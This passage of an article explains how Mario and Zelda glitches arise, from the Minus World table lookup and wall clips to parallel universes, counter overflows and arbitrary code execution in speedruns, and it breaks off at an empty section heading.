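# Video game exploits and what they show about unanticipated behavior in programmed systems

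## How a game runs, and what makes a behavior unintended

A glitch is behavior in a video game that its designers did not intend. An exploit is a glitch that a player uses on purpose to gain something, such as a faster finish or a higher score. Players have been collecting both for about four decades. Many glitches only garble the picture, but others let a character walk through walls or skip most of a game. The most drastic kind, arbitrary code execution, makes the console run instructions the player supplies.

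The Minus World of *Super Mario Bros.*, which Nintendo released for its NES console in 1985, was one of the first glitches to become famous. The player steers Mario to the right through a series of levels, from World 1-1 to World 8-4. A hidden room near the end of World 1-2, the warp zone, has three pipes that lead to later worlds. Players found they could squeeze Mario through the wall of this room before it had scrolled fully into view. If he then goes down the left or right pipe, he arrives in an underwater level labeled "World  -1". The pipe at the end of this level leads back to its beginning, so nobody can finish it. Shigeru Miyamoto, who designed the game, denied that the level was deliberate, according to Axios' *The Super Mario "glitch" that started it all* (2025).

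As Boudreau reported in *Super Mario Bros' Glitch World* (2016), the usual explanation among players was wrong. They thought the cause was that the game had not yet displayed a number above the pipe. Understanding the real cause requires some knowledge of how the game runs.

### One frame

A programmer known as doppelganger reconstructed the game's instructions from the cartridge and commented them line by line, and Andy McFadden later reformatted the result. Their listing, *SuperMarioBros Disassembly*, contains one central routine. The console repeats this routine for every picture on the screen, 60 times a second on American and Japanese machines, and each repetition is called a frame.

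At the start of each frame, the program sends the picture it prepared during the previous frame to the video hardware. It then reads the controller and counts down its timers. Next, it converts the pressed buttons into a speed for Mario, adds that speed to his position, scrolls the screen if necessary, and only then checks whether he overlaps the ground or a wall. After that, it updates enemies and other objects and prepares the new picture.

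The game moves Mario before it checks for collisions, so he can spend part of a frame inside a wall. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024), a study of 237 glitches in four Mario games, explains that the game moves him back out of this impossible position once the motion is complete. Players reach the warp zone by getting Mario into the wall so that this correction pushes him out on the far side.

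The program keeps enemies in six entity slots, which are fixed spaces in memory that it processes in order on every frame. A growing vine, the flag on the flagpole, and an invisible marker near the warp zone each take a slot too.

### Two kilobytes of state

The cartridge holds 40 KB of read-only memory (ROM), and McFadden remarked in *Super Mario Bros. Disassembly* (2020) on how much gameplay its developers fit into that space. The program and its tables take up 32 KB, and the graphics take up 8 KB. The console has 2 KB of working memory (RAM), which holds everything the program has to change during play, such as Mario's position and speed, the timers, the number of lives, and the current world. The contents of that memory at one moment are the game state.

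Memory was scarce, so the programmers reused it. The disassembly gives eleven names to a single byte of the first entity slot. The byte can hold a squid's speed, the counter for an explosion or the resting height of a spring, depending on which object occupies the slot, but its value doesn't indicate which meaning applies.

Instructions and data share the same memory. At one point in the ROM, the processor reads the number 32 as an instruction to call a subroutine. Seven bytes later, 32 is part of the screen address where the game prints the name MARIO. The NES processor has no circuitry for marking regions of memory as instructions or data, and arbitrary code execution depends on this. The processor executes whatever bytes it is directed to, so only the correctness of the program keeps it from executing data.

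### The path to World 36

In *the minus world explained v2.0* (2024), doppelganger showed that the trouble in World 1-2 starts with one byte, which records both whether Mario is in a warp zone and which one. The invisible marker raises the byte from 0 to 1 as the player approaches. A second marker, further to the right, sets it to 4 when the room has scrolled fully into view, just as the game prints "WELCOME TO WARP ZONE!". When Mario enters a pipe, the program keeps only the byte's two lowest binary digits and uses them to pick a row from a table of destinations.

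| Row | Left pipe | Middle pipe | Right pipe | Where the designers meant it to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | World 4 | World 3 | World 2 | End of World 1-2 |
| 1 | World 36 | World 5 | World 36 | End of World 4-2 |
| 2 | World 8 | World 7 | World 6 | Secret area of World 4-2 |

A value of 4 gives row 0, which is correct. A player who slips through the wall and stops before the second marker leaves the byte at 1, and the program selects row 1.

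The designers put the two 36s in that row deliberately. The game uses each number both as a destination and as the picture tile to print above the pipe, and tile 36 is blank. The warp zone at the end of World 4-2 has only a middle pipe, so the designers needed blanks on either side, and it didn't matter that 36 was also a destination because there were no pipes there to enter. The warp zone in World 1-2 has three pipes. If Mario enters one of the outer two while the game is using that row, the program sends him to World 36-1, and the screen shows a blank where the 36 should be.

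World 36 does not exist, but the program still looks it up in a table with entries for eight worlds. It reads past the end of the table and finds the byte 51. It then uses 51 as a position in a second table, which is only 36 bytes long, so it reads past the end again and gets a 1 from a list of enemy data. Area 1 happens to be the underwater level used for Worlds 2-2 and 7-2. The level loops for a similar reason. Its exit pipe gets its destination from markers that each take effect only in a particular world, and a marker stores the world in three binary digits, enough for Worlds 1 to 8. No marker matches World 36, so the destination doesn't change and the pipe leads back to the start. On the Japanese disk version, the lookup finds different level data, and the same trick leads to three different levels that a player can finish, according to Super Mario Wiki's *Minus World*.

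According to doppelganger, Nintendo blamed the wall trick, and the arcade version lacks the ceiling bricks that players had used for it. Removing the bricks blocked one route but did not change the lookup, and players have since found other ways past the wall in the arcade game. In the remake *Super Mario All-Stars*, the pipe leads to World 4-1 whatever route Mario took.

### Design, program, hardware

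A glitch occurs when what the designers wanted, what the program specifies, and what the hardware does don't all match. In the Minus World, the designers wanted a blank space on the screen, but the program treated that blank as World 36, and the console ran the program correctly.

Gaps between program and hardware are rarer. Forward and colleagues mention a player of *Super Mario 64* who completed a level with the help of what people believe was a cosmic ray flipping one bit of the console's memory, a change the program did not call for. A more ordinary case is swapping cartridges while the console is on, which can damage it. At startup, *Super Mario Bros.* tests a few bytes to decide whether the memory still holds its own data from an earlier session. After a swap from Nintendo's *Tennis*, the test can pass, and the game then uses a footstep counter from *Tennis* as the number of the last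 world played. The program relies on a property of the memory that the hardware does not guarantee.

The designers' intentions are the hardest of the three to establish, since nobody wrote them down in full. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) found no consensus among players or scholars on what counts as a glitch. Intentions can also change after release, and a glitch is hard to call unintended once its developers choose to keep it. In the interview *Too Difficult Even for a Developer*, Nintendo developers recall that for the remake they fixed bugs that might interfere with progress and wanted to keep the harmless ones.

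Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible, and their communities set the rules for which techniques are allowed. The "any%" category allows almost any means of reaching the end, while "glitchless" categories ban whatever techniques the community votes to call glitches. To make a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), a player builds a list of inputs frame by frame in an emulator, software that imitates a console and lets the user pause the game, save its state and inspect its memory. The player then replays the finished list. According to TASVideos, a site devoted to such runs, some tricks in *Super Mario Bros.* require this frame-by-frame control. Replay works because the game is deterministic. Even its random numbers come from bytes that the program sets to a fixed value at startup and shuffles by a fixed rule, so the same buttons on the same frames always produce the same result.

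The program is therefore the only layer that someone has specified completely. It determines the next state for every state and every combination of buttons, including states that no designer pictured. The game it specifies is slightly different from the one Nintendo had in mind. Specification gaming is meeting the literal objective a system was given while defeating the purpose of that objective. AI researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward.

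### Why complete rules do not make behavior foreseeable

Even with every rule written down, there are too many possibilities to work out in advance everything the game can do. Two kilobytes of memory hold 16,384 binary digits, which can take 2^16384 different states, or about 10^4932, while the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of the states never occur in play, but the listing does not show which ones do. There are also too many input sequences to check. The controller has eight buttons and so 256 combinations per frame, which allows about 10^144 different sequences in a single second of play.

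For programs in general, analyzing the code cannot reliably replace the enumeration. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a procedure existed, one could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property.

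"Some sequence of buttons leads to World 36" is such a property, and it shows how the theorem follows from Turing's. A game can run any program in the background and open a door to World 36 only when that program stops. Anyone who could always tell whether the door will open could also tell whether the program stops.

That game is contrived, but *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) shows the same result for ordinary Mario levels. The paper starts from the counter machine, a very simple kind of computer. It has a few counters, each holding a whole number with no upper limit, and a list of instructions: add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stop. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that no procedure can tell, for every counter machine, whether it stops, even if the machines have only two counters.

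In a Mario level, the number of Goombas (small walking enemies) in a chamber can serve as a counter. Mario can take three paths past the chamber: one adds a Goomba, one removes a Goomba and is impassable if there are none, and one is safe only when the chamber is empty. In some of the games, one or two Goombas slip through at a time, and the proof allows for that. Demaine and colleagues connect these chambers so that Mario has to follow the machine's instructions in order, and they put the goal where the machine stops. Mario can finish the level exactly when the machine halts, so no procedure can determine for every level whether it can be solved. Trying every sequence of button presses will eventually find a solution if one exists, but will go on forever if none does.

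The result covers the *New Super Mario Bros.* series and both *Super Mario Maker* games, and in one case a universal machine, able to imitate any other, fits on a single screen. The proofs require changes to the games, assuming unlimited enemies and either no timer or an enormous one. The real *New Super Mario Bros. Wii* stops producing Goombas from a pipe once eight are on screen. The result does not cover the 1985 original. For a generalized version of that game, in which the screen spans the whole level, *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (2012) proves the weaker result that deciding whether Mario can reach the goal is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

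Questions about the real cartridge are still decidable because its memory is finite. In principle, a computer could start from the moment of power-on, try all 256 button combinations, record every new state and continue from there until no new states appeared. This procedure would eventually end and find every glitch that button presses can reach. The only obstacle is the number of states, which is too large to search in practice. For a game that people can buy, Rice's theorem and the Mario proofs are therefore a reason not to expect a general shortcut.

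Programmers can sometimes prevent a glitch without foreseeing it. The world number occupies one byte, so *Super Mario Bros.* has 256 possible worlds, of which Nintendo designed eight. A single comparison before the lookup, rejecting any world above 8, would have blocked World 36. It would not have stopped the middle pipe from sending Mario to World 5 after he passes through the same wall, because World 5 is a valid world. The value that selects it is wrong only because the program has not yet updated it.

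## Glitches from timing, leftover state, number limits and badly drawn boundaries

The value that sends Mario to World 5 is out of date but undamaged. Many glitches similarly occur without memory corruption (a read or write that lands in memory meant for something else). The program runs exactly as written, but the player finds a way to break an assumption the programmers made about Mario's position, speed or timing.

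Forward and colleagues traced glitches in the four Mario games they studied to programming errors. They relied on what happens on screen and did not read the code, so some of their explanations are educated guesses. Players who have studied the games' code and memory can often supply the missing details.

### The wall jump

In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario can normally jump only from the ground, but a player who runs him into a wall at the right height can make him jump again, off the wall. According to Forward and colleagues, this happens because, while Mario is briefly inside the wall, the game finishes its jump logic before correcting his position.

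According to TASVideos, the game checks whether Mario is standing on something by looking for a solid block beneath his feet, even while it is pushing him out of a wall. A wall is a stack of blocks, each 16 pixels high. If Mario is at least one pixel inside the wall and his feet are at the boundary between two blocks, the game detects the lower block beneath him and lets him jump. The programmers had assumed that a block under Mario's feet is always a floor.

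Players use the jump to climb walls. It can also give Mario a foothold just below a ceiling, from which he can enter the wall and walk through it. According to Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario Bros. glitches*, the glitch also exists in *Super Mario Bros. 3*, *Super Mario World* and *Yoshi's Island*.

### Pushed out on the wrong side

The correction can itself cause glitches. When Mario is inside a wall and in the air, the game pushes him in the opposite direction from the player's steering. This gets him out if the player ran into the wall and is still holding the same button, but if the player steers away from the wall at the right moment, the game pushes him deeper into it. Forward and colleagues describe a version called the wall moonwalk, in which Mario turns around just before he enters the wall and comes out on the far side. Speedrunners skip whole sections of the game this way.

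When Mario is standing, steering has no effect. The game instead uses the position of his upper body relative to the wall's left edge, according to TASVideos. This makes the trick easier with big Mario, because a crouching jump into the corner under a ceiling puts his head far enough inside for the game to push him to the right.

### Leftover state

A program often has to reset a value when an event ends, and programmers can overlook an unusual way for it to end. In World 5-2 of *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario can climb a vine to a bonus area in the clouds. If an enemy's hammer kills him while he is on the vine, he restarts the level and seems to be climbing an invisible vine.

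Players found a variant of this nearly 30 years after the game's release. If Luigi dies on the vine in World 5-2 of a two-player game, a vine sprouts from the ground in World 1-2 on Mario's next turn. Super Mario Wiki explains that a vine normally grows like this when a player arrives in the bonus area. Luigi died on his way there, and the game applies his unfinished arrival to Mario's level. Mario can hold on to the vine and collect unlimited extra lives.

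In *Super Mario Bros. 3*, Mario travels between levels on a map, part of which he crosses by boat. An item called the warp whistle takes him to a separate island. If he uses it while in the boat, he arrives on foot but can walk on the sea. Forward and colleagues suspect that the game stores a yes-or-no value for whether Mario can cross water and does not reset it when the whistle takes him out of the boat.

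A value can also be right for one part of the screen and out of date for another. *Super Mario Bros.* has a single variable for where pipes and vines lead, and updates it as the screen scrolls. This works as long as Mario stays near the middle of the screen. If the player gets him further to the right than usual, he can reach a pipe before the update, and the pipe takes him where the previous entrance led. In World 4-2, players can use this to reach the warp zone through a pipe, without revealing the hidden vine that the designers meant them to find first.

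Mario's power-ups show what can happen when a program stores related facts in two places. One variable holds his size and another holds his upgrade level. When an enemy hits big Mario, the game resets his upgrade level at once but changes his size only after finishing all its collision checks. If he touches the boss Bowser on the same frame as the ax that ends the level, the level ends before his size changes. Mario stays big, but one more hit will kill him as if he were small. The next mushroom shrinks him, and a fire flower then lets him throw fireballs while small, a combination the designers did not provide.

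*Super Mario 64* (1996) has 240 slots for objects and records which slot holds the one Mario is carrying. Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario 64 glitches* explains that an object can vanish just as Mario grabs it, for instance because a crate breaks. The record then points to an empty slot, and whatever the game loads into that slot next appears in Mario's hands, even if the designers didn't mean him to carry it. Players call this cloning. They can collect a cloned coin again because the game fails to mark it as collected, so it comes back when its group reloads.

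### Checks made too early

Sometimes a program checks a condition, does something else, and then acts as if the condition still held. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Forward and colleagues found such errors in *Super Mario 64* but in none of the three older games.

One glitch in Super Mario 64 involves MIPS, a yellow rabbit that Mario can catch in the castle basement and carry around. The game checks that they are within bounds while Mario carries the rabbit. When he puts it down, the game shifts him by a few pixels, because the figure of Mario holding a rabbit is bigger than the figure of Mario alone, but it doesn't check his new position. The shift is backward according to Forward and colleagues and forward according to Super Mario Wiki, but both agree that it can carry him through a door, including one that is supposed to stay shut until the player has collected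 30 stars. According to TASVideos, runs with as few stars as possible once depended on this trick, but it is now obsolete.

The other example is a race up a mountain against a turtle, Koopa the Quick. Koopa offers the race when Mario comes near, but if Mario is in the air, the offer doesn't appear until he lands. The programmers assumed that he would land a moment later and still be close by. With a winged cap and a series of cannons, the player can keep Mario off the ground all the way to the finish. According to The Mushroom Kingdom's *Super Mario 64 (N64)*, the offer then appears at the finish, and when the player accepts, the timer starts and immediately stops at zero.

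According to Ukikipedia's *Footrace with Koopa the Quick*, Koopa forbids the cannon as cheating, but the game does not guard against impossible times. The game deactivates Koopa when Mario reaches the flag and does not reactivate him, so the player gets a time on the clock but cannot get the star for winning the race. Without this glitch, the best time on the game's own clock is 1.7 seconds.

In the original Japanese release, the same wait for a landing could keep other objects frozen. When Mario stomps on a certain kind of switch, the game freezes other objects until the player closes a text box. If he jumps or slides off as he presses the switch, the text box does not open until he is standing again. Until then, he can move among the frozen objects and collect stars that do not disappear. Nintendo fixed this in later releases.

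A game can also miss a collision if its checks are too far apart. *Super Mario 64* runs at 30 frames per second, and in most situations it moves Mario in four steps per frame and checks for collisions at each step. At ordinary speeds, the steps are short enough that at least one lands in any wall in his path. At very high speeds, he can be in front of a wall after one step and behind it after the next.

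Players reach such speeds with the backwards long jump. A long jump normally carries Mario forward, and the programmers set no limit on his backward speed. On stairs, some slopes and rising elevators, he can jump backward, land almost at once and jump again before he slows down. According to TASVideos, each jump increases his speed by 45 to 50 percent. A staircase near the end of the game seems endless because the game keeps moving Mario back down until he has 70 stars. At high speed he jumps past the spot that triggers this, and speedrunners now have a category for finishing the game with no stars.

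### Parallel universes

The backwards long jump also lets players reach what they call parallel universes. These exist because *Super Mario 64* uses two kinds of number for the same position.

The game stores Mario's coordinates as floating-point numbers, which can have fractions and become extremely large. To find the floor below him or the ceiling above him, it first converts each coordinate to a signed 16-bit integer, a whole number from -32,768 to 32,767. Super Mario 64 Source's *surface_collision.h File Reference* reproduces a comment from the reconstructed source code that links the parallel universes to this conversion. The same file sets the level boundary at 8,192 units, so inside a level the conversion removes only the fraction.

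Suppose Mario reaches coordinate 65,636. In binary, this is 10000000001100100, which has seventeen digits. The conversion keeps the last sixteen and drops the 1 at the front, which is worth 65,536. That leaves 100, so the game checks for a floor at 100, finds the one in the real level, and lets Mario stand on it in what should be empty space.

Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe* uses 40,000 as an example, which has sixteen binary digits. In a signed 16-bit integer, the first digit counts as -32,768 instead of 32,768, so the game reads 40,000 as -25,536. That position is outside the level, and Mario cannot go there.

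| Mario's coordinate | Amount the conversion removes | Coordinate used to find the floor | Within the level boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 40,000 | 65,536 | -25,536 | No |
| 65,636 | 65,536 | 100 | Yes |
| 262,244 | 262,144 | 100 | Yes |

The result is a grid of invisible copies of the level's floors, 65,536 units apart. Walls and most objects do not repeat, because the game uses Mario's original floating-point position to check for collisions with them. The console freezes if the camera follows Mario into a copy, so players first fix the camera in place in the real level.

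Mario has to move at 262,144 units per frame (4 × 65,536) to get there. The game divides each frame's movement into four steps and cancels the remaining movement if any step would put him out of bounds, so every step has to take him from one copy to another. For comparison, TASVideos lists a limit of 48 units per frame for running on steep slopes. At a speed gain of 45 to 50 percent per jump, 22 to 24 backwards long jumps would take him from 48 to 262,144.

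Players do this because the copies have no walls. Suppose Mario starts at 100 and moves at 262,544 units per frame, so that each step covers 65,636 units. The game looks for floors at 200, 300, 400 and 500. If it finds them, Mario has advanced 400 units across the level's floor plan without hitting a wall, and he can later return to the real level at a different spot. Tool-assisted speedruns have used parallel universes to reach a door in the castle moat that is normally under water. According to TASVideos, the team behind this trick first had to find a place near the lake where Mario could build up several thousand units of speed.

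Other players try to press the jump button as rarely as possible, so they can't build up speed with long strings of jumps. They have to use other glitches, which takes 12 hours according to Forward and colleagues.

The copies behave differently in the vertical direction. The game uses the converted height to find a floor or ceiling but the original height to determine what happens to Mario. High above the level, he therefore behaves as if stuck in a ceiling. Far below it, the game usually snaps him up to the floor it found. The grid is also limited in practice, because floating-point numbers become more widely spaced as they grow, and far from the center Mario can no longer get from one coordinate to the next. Beyond about 2.1 billion units, the conversion crashes the console.

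The spacing of these numbers also matters over short distances. In 2024, the player Sjmhrp found that a rolling log in one Super Mario 64 level can drift out of place, because the game stores its speed more finely than its position and rounding errors build up. GamesRadar+'s *Behold, a Super Mario 64 player discovered that a 34-frame loop repeated* reports that repeating a 34-frame loop 2.8 million times, over 36 days, moves the log through a cliff, though nobody has found a use for this.

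### Too many lives

In *Super Mario Bros.*, a player with exactly 128 lives who loses one gets an immediate game over. According to Super Mario Wiki, the likely cause is that the game stores the number of lives in a signed byte, which can hold only values from -128 to 127. In a signed byte, the binary digits for 128 mean -128, and a negative number of lives would end the game. The developers may not have expected anyone to collect that many lives, but players can gain them endlessly by bouncing on a turtle. In the remake, the count stops at 128.

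*Super Mario 64* counts up to 999 coins in a level but saves the record in a single byte, so it records 999 as 231, the remainder after dividing by 256. In the original Japanese release, the program should have set the number of coins back to 999 when a player collected the thousandth coin, but it mistakenly set the number of lives to 999 instead. The game stores lives in one signed byte, in which the bits for 231 mean -25, so the screen displayed "M25", with M for minus.

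Players can exploit a counter's limit at zero. In *The Lost Levels*, the Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.*, a player who finishes a castle with the timer at 000 receives the bonus for 1,000 remaining seconds, or 50,000 points. Presumably the game subtracts a second before it checks whether any are left. Some players seeking a high score do this in every castle, for a total of 600,000 points.

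### Badly drawn boundaries

In other cases the mistake is in the layout of a level. After collecting all 120 stars in *Super Mario 64*, the player can use a cannon to reach the castle roof. The designers assumed the roof was out of reach until then, but Mario can get there with a well-timed jump from a grassy slope beside the castle.

Badly drawn boundaries can also get in the player's way. In *Super Mario 64*, where the corners of a level's surfaces should line up but don't, a sliver of ceiling or out-of-bounds space can stick out, and Mario bumps into what looks like thin air. In the forum discussion *Super Mario 64's invisible walls explained once and for all*, one player recalled a hunch that it was better to jump at such places fast, though it seemed like superstition at the time. The hunch was right, because the slivers can be a single unit wide and Mario is less likely to hit one when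 he is moving quickly.

In Super Mario 64, Mario can leave through one door in a snowy level, but for 28 years players could not get him in through it. HotHardware's *Super Mario 64's Secret Door Is Finally Opened After 28 Years* explains that the door works from outside, but the wall around it pushes Mario away before he can touch it. If he slips through the wall, he falls because there is no floor behind it. A player called Alexpalix opened the door by combining a known trick that uses a penguin to get Mario through the wall with another that turns him around in mid-air. According to Tom's Hardware's *28 years later, unopenable door in Super Mario 64's Cool, Cool Mountain*, he got the idea from a video that explains the game's invisible walls.

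A misplaced object can have similar effects. In the last level, the designers put a group of three Goombas too close to the edge of a platform, so the third appears over a pit. The program places every new Goomba on the nearest floor below it, which here is the invisible barrier at the bottom that kills anything that falls. One frame later, the program deactivates the Goomba because Mario is too far away, so players can never collect its coin.

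### Glitches that designers adopted

Developers sometimes keep behavior they did not foresee, such as the combos in *Street Fighter II* (1991), a fighting game by Capcom. A player who times several attacks correctly can land them all before the opponent can recover. Noritaka Funamizu, a producer at Capcom, said he noticed this while checking a bonus stage for bugs. He thought the timing was too difficult for combos to be very useful, but he left them in, and they became a standard part of fighting games.

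Rocket jumping has a similar history. In shooters such as *Quake* (1996), an explosion pushes away anyone nearby, including the player who caused it. Players found that they could reach ledges too high for an ordinary jump by firing a rocket at their own feet, though they lost some health. Valve later added a rocket launcher to its shooter *Team Fortress 2* that does no damage, so that players could practice the jump.

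Nintendo has adopted several of the Mario glitches. In the original *Super Mario Bros.*, a player who gets Mario over the flagpole at the end of a level finds only an empty path. In *The Lost Levels*, the designers hid warp zones beyond two of the flagpoles. In one challenge in the later game *NES Remix*, the player must defeat 20 enemies as the small Mario with fireballs. Nintendo removed the backwards long jump from a re-release of *Super Mario 64* by setting Mario's speed to zero whenever he starts a long jump while moving backward. The jump is also missing from the *Super Mario 3D All-Stars* collection, according to The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)*. But an official LEGO set based on the game has a mission in which the player reenacts the jump to earn a star.

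Whether a glitch is welcome depends partly on whom it affects. The six players interviewed for *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) objected to exploits mainly when they spoiled a game for someone else. Developers also have their own interests. Backus cites research by Švelch on two games that came from the same developers and sold advantages for real money. In one, the developers patched a bug that let players get around the purchases and gave them an unfair advantage. In the other, players could gather materials with slightly less time and effort than normal. This did not directly replace anything on sale, and the developers declared it a feature.

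## From a stray memory write to running the player's own program

In the Minus World and the parallel universes, the processor executed only instructions that Nintendo had written. Arbitrary code execution (ACE) removes that limit. It usually takes four stages:

1. A bug makes the game write to the wrong place in memory, or sends the processor to the wrong place.
2. The processor arrives at memory that holds game data, such as the positions of enemies.
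3. The player has already shaped this data through ordinary play.
4. The processor executes the data as instructions.

In Digital Trends' *How Zelda*, the speedrunner dannyb says that running the player's own program requires close control over some part of memory and a way to send the processor there.

The faulty lookup behind World 36 only selected the wrong level. Many games also have tables that list where the routine for each type of object begins. If a game makes a similar mistake and reads past the end of one of these tables, the processor continues at whatever location the number there gives.

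### Object positions as instructions

*Super Mario World* (1990) is a game for the SNES, the successor to the NES. Mario can ride Yoshi, a dinosaur that catches things with its tongue and swallows them. Players have found several ways to skip from an early level to the closing credits, a trick they call a credits warp.

An early version by the player antaasas depended on a bug in the emulator. Masterjun's *Submission #3957* (2013) is a tool-assisted speedrun that works on a real console and takes 1 minute and 40 seconds. It makes the game create an object of a type the designers never used. The game looks up this object's routine incorrectly, and the processor jumps to the table of picture tiles to draw on the screen. The table has four bytes for each tile: its horizontal position, vertical position, number and properties. A player can set the positions by moving objects, but has almost no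 control over the other two bytes.

Masterjun needed eleven bytes of instructions to start the credits. Setting them all by positioning objects would have been very hard, perhaps impossible, so he used the table for a single three-byte instruction. It sends the processor to the memory where the console stores the state of the controller buttons. Two of the bytes are the position of a switch that Mario can carry. The third is the number of the switch's picture tile, which happens to have the right value.

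The switch must also be in the right entity slot. The game gives each new object the highest free slot and removes most objects when they leave the screen. Yoshis stay, so the player creates five of them to fill the upper slots. A later step requires a mushroom, which would appear beside the wrong Yoshi, so the player then sacrifices four.

The buttons pressed in the last four frames are the program. It changes the game mode, a variable that determines whether the game runs a level, the map or the credits. Four controllers supply only eight bytes per frame, so the program has to wait for the next frame and read the buttons again. On a real console the new data arrives slightly late, and the processor reads a mixture of old and new bytes. Masterjun found button presses that work despite this, though he called the result very unstable.

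In January 2014, a team played another of his runs live at Awesome Games Done Quick, a speedrunning marathon for charity, using a replay device plugged into the controller ports of a real console. According to Masterjun (2014), in *Submission #4156*, roughly the first 100 seconds are the same as in the 2013 run. The inputs then loaded two other games, *Snake* and *Pong*, instead of starting the credits. The device imitated eight controllers, and the program read them three times per frame, for 48 bytes per frame, or about 2,900 per second. The run never finishes *Super Mario World*, so the site that publishes such runs accepted it in a category of its own.

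### Eating an enemy

Four months later, Masterjun cut the credits warp to 42 seconds with a different bug. *Submission #4315* (Masterjun, 2014) explains that every type of object has a flag that determines whether it gives Mario a power-up when Yoshi eats it. The developers accidentally set this flag for Chargin' Chuck, an enemy dressed as an American football player. The mistake did no harm because another flag prevents Yoshi's tongue from catching him.

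Players get around that protection with a coin. If Mario touches the coin just as Yoshi's tongue catches it, the coin disappears, but the game still records that the tongue is holding the object in the coin's slot. If a Chuck then appears in that slot, the game treats him as the object on the tongue, and Yoshi swallows him. Cloning in *Super Mario 64* depends on a similar leftover record.

The game has no routine for a Chuck power-up, so it looks up a wrong location and sends the processor to a range of addresses where the console has no memory. When the processor tries to read its next instruction, no chip supplies a value, so the processor executes whatever value was last on the wires. Players call this open bus. Each instruction can leave a new value on the wires, which becomes the next instruction.

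Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019), in *Submission #6432*, trace this chain step by step. The player can influence some of the values, for instance by pressing certain buttons at the right moment. The chain also depends on what they call a "miracle". At one address, only some of the wires have a new value, and the combination happens to form an instruction that effectively disables interrupts. This lets the processor get through a few hundred meaningless instructions and reach the controller data without an interrupt throwing it back. They also wrote shorter programs that worked in an emulator, but none of them worked on a console.

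No human can enter a new program on every frame, but a player called Jeffw356 found a version of the warp that relies on placing objects instead, and performed it in an emulator. Hackaday reported that in January 2015 the speedrunner SethBling repeated it by hand on a real SNES in just under six minutes. He put objects at exact positions and had Yoshi eat a Chuck, which made the processor execute the table of horizontal positions as instructions. A day later he improved his time to 4:49 and took the record from Jeffw356, according to The A.V. Club's *A speedrunner tricked Super Mario World into ending in 6 minutes*.

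SethBling later beat the game in under a minute. Kotaku Australia's *People Can Now Beat Super Mario World In Less Than A Minute* explains that he connected four controllers and kept certain buttons pressed. The pressed buttons gave him some fixed bytes of instructions besides those he made with objects.

### An overflow from a saved game

The shortest of these runs, *Submission #5883* (Masterjun, 2018), takes 11 seconds and instead starts from a corrupted saved game, which a player can produce by resetting the console while the game is saving. The game tests each file with a checksum, a number it calculates from the file's contents. The checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so some corrupted files pass.

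One corrupted value in the file makes the game load graphics from the wrong places, including the save memory. The game decompresses the graphics into a buffer of 3,072 bytes without checking whether they fit. The output continues for about 50,000 bytes past the end of the buffer, until it overwrites a routine that the game keeps in working memory and runs on almost every frame. When the game next calls that routine, the processor jumps to the usual address and runs the player's instructions, which have replaced the game's.

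The run also skips shaping the data through play, because the save file already contains the program. The site rejected the run for breaking its rules. Masterjun had argued that the accepted record also depended on save memory, since it needed one byte to have a value that the approved emulators happened to supply.

Players were still finding new routes in 2026. In February, oddboo posted one that reaches ACE in 40 seconds and uses it to make Mario swim through a level without water (*User Files for Super Mario World*, 2026). In July, *Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026) presented a run of more than two and a half hours that replaces the game's music, graphics and text while the game is running. The run still begins with Masterjun's setup. Its creator did not understand some of the basics of ACE when he started, and learned them while making it, with help from ChatGPT. Players also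 achieved ACE in the original *Super Mario Bros.* that year.

### A rock that no longer exists

*The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998), a Nintendo 64 game, has a use-after-free bug, meaning that the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it for other purposes. When the hero, Link, picks up a rock, the game stores the rock's memory address. While he carries the rock, the game keeps updating that memory with the position of his hands and the angle he faces.

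ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Overview* explains how the rock can vanish without the game clearing the reference. The game stops updating objects that are far from the camera. If Link enters a new area while carrying a rock that has stopped updating, the game unloads the rock and may load something else in its place. It then overwrites parts of whatever it loaded there with Link's position and angle. Players call this stale reference manipulation.

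In *Super Mario 64*, a leftover reference can only lead to another object, because the memory slots it points to hold nothing else. *Ocarina of Time* keeps objects and the routines that control them in a shared region of memory, the heap, so a leftover reference can make the game write Link's angle into an instruction.

Without going that far, players can change an object's variables, such as the contents of a treasure chest. They can also change a reference to a routine so that the game runs a different part of its own program. One such routine gives Link nearly every item. TechSpot reported that the player ZFG1 used a leftover reference to summon an Arwing, a spaceship from *Star Fox 64*. Players had previously needed a cheat device to see it. Nintendo had reused the ship's movements for a dragon and left the whole ship in the game's files.

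To run their own instructions, players first have to arrange the heap. In a TAS of 6 minutes and 37 seconds that TASVideos describes, Link walks back and forth between two areas until one of the game's routines loads in the right place. He then drops the rock that he is no longer holding. His angle, which must be one of 44 out of 65,536, changes an instruction so that the processor jumps to the memory holding Link's data. The player has already set two more of his angles, stored there side by side, to form a jump to the controller data. Six frames of button presses then start the credits.

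Human runners use the name they give Link at the start of the game as part of their program. According to Digital Trends, the record for finishing the game by any means stood at 3 minutes 54 seconds, compared with about 3 hours 40 minutes without glitches. The community bans ACE in its other main categories.

Players have used this bug, like the one in *Super Mario World*, to do more than reach the credits. At a charity marathon in 2022, a speedrunner called Savestate prepared the console by hand, and a replay device then loaded new graphics, music and a new plot through the controller ports. According to *Legend of Zelda* (2023), the summary of a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, neither the cartridge nor the console was modified.

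### Throwing away items

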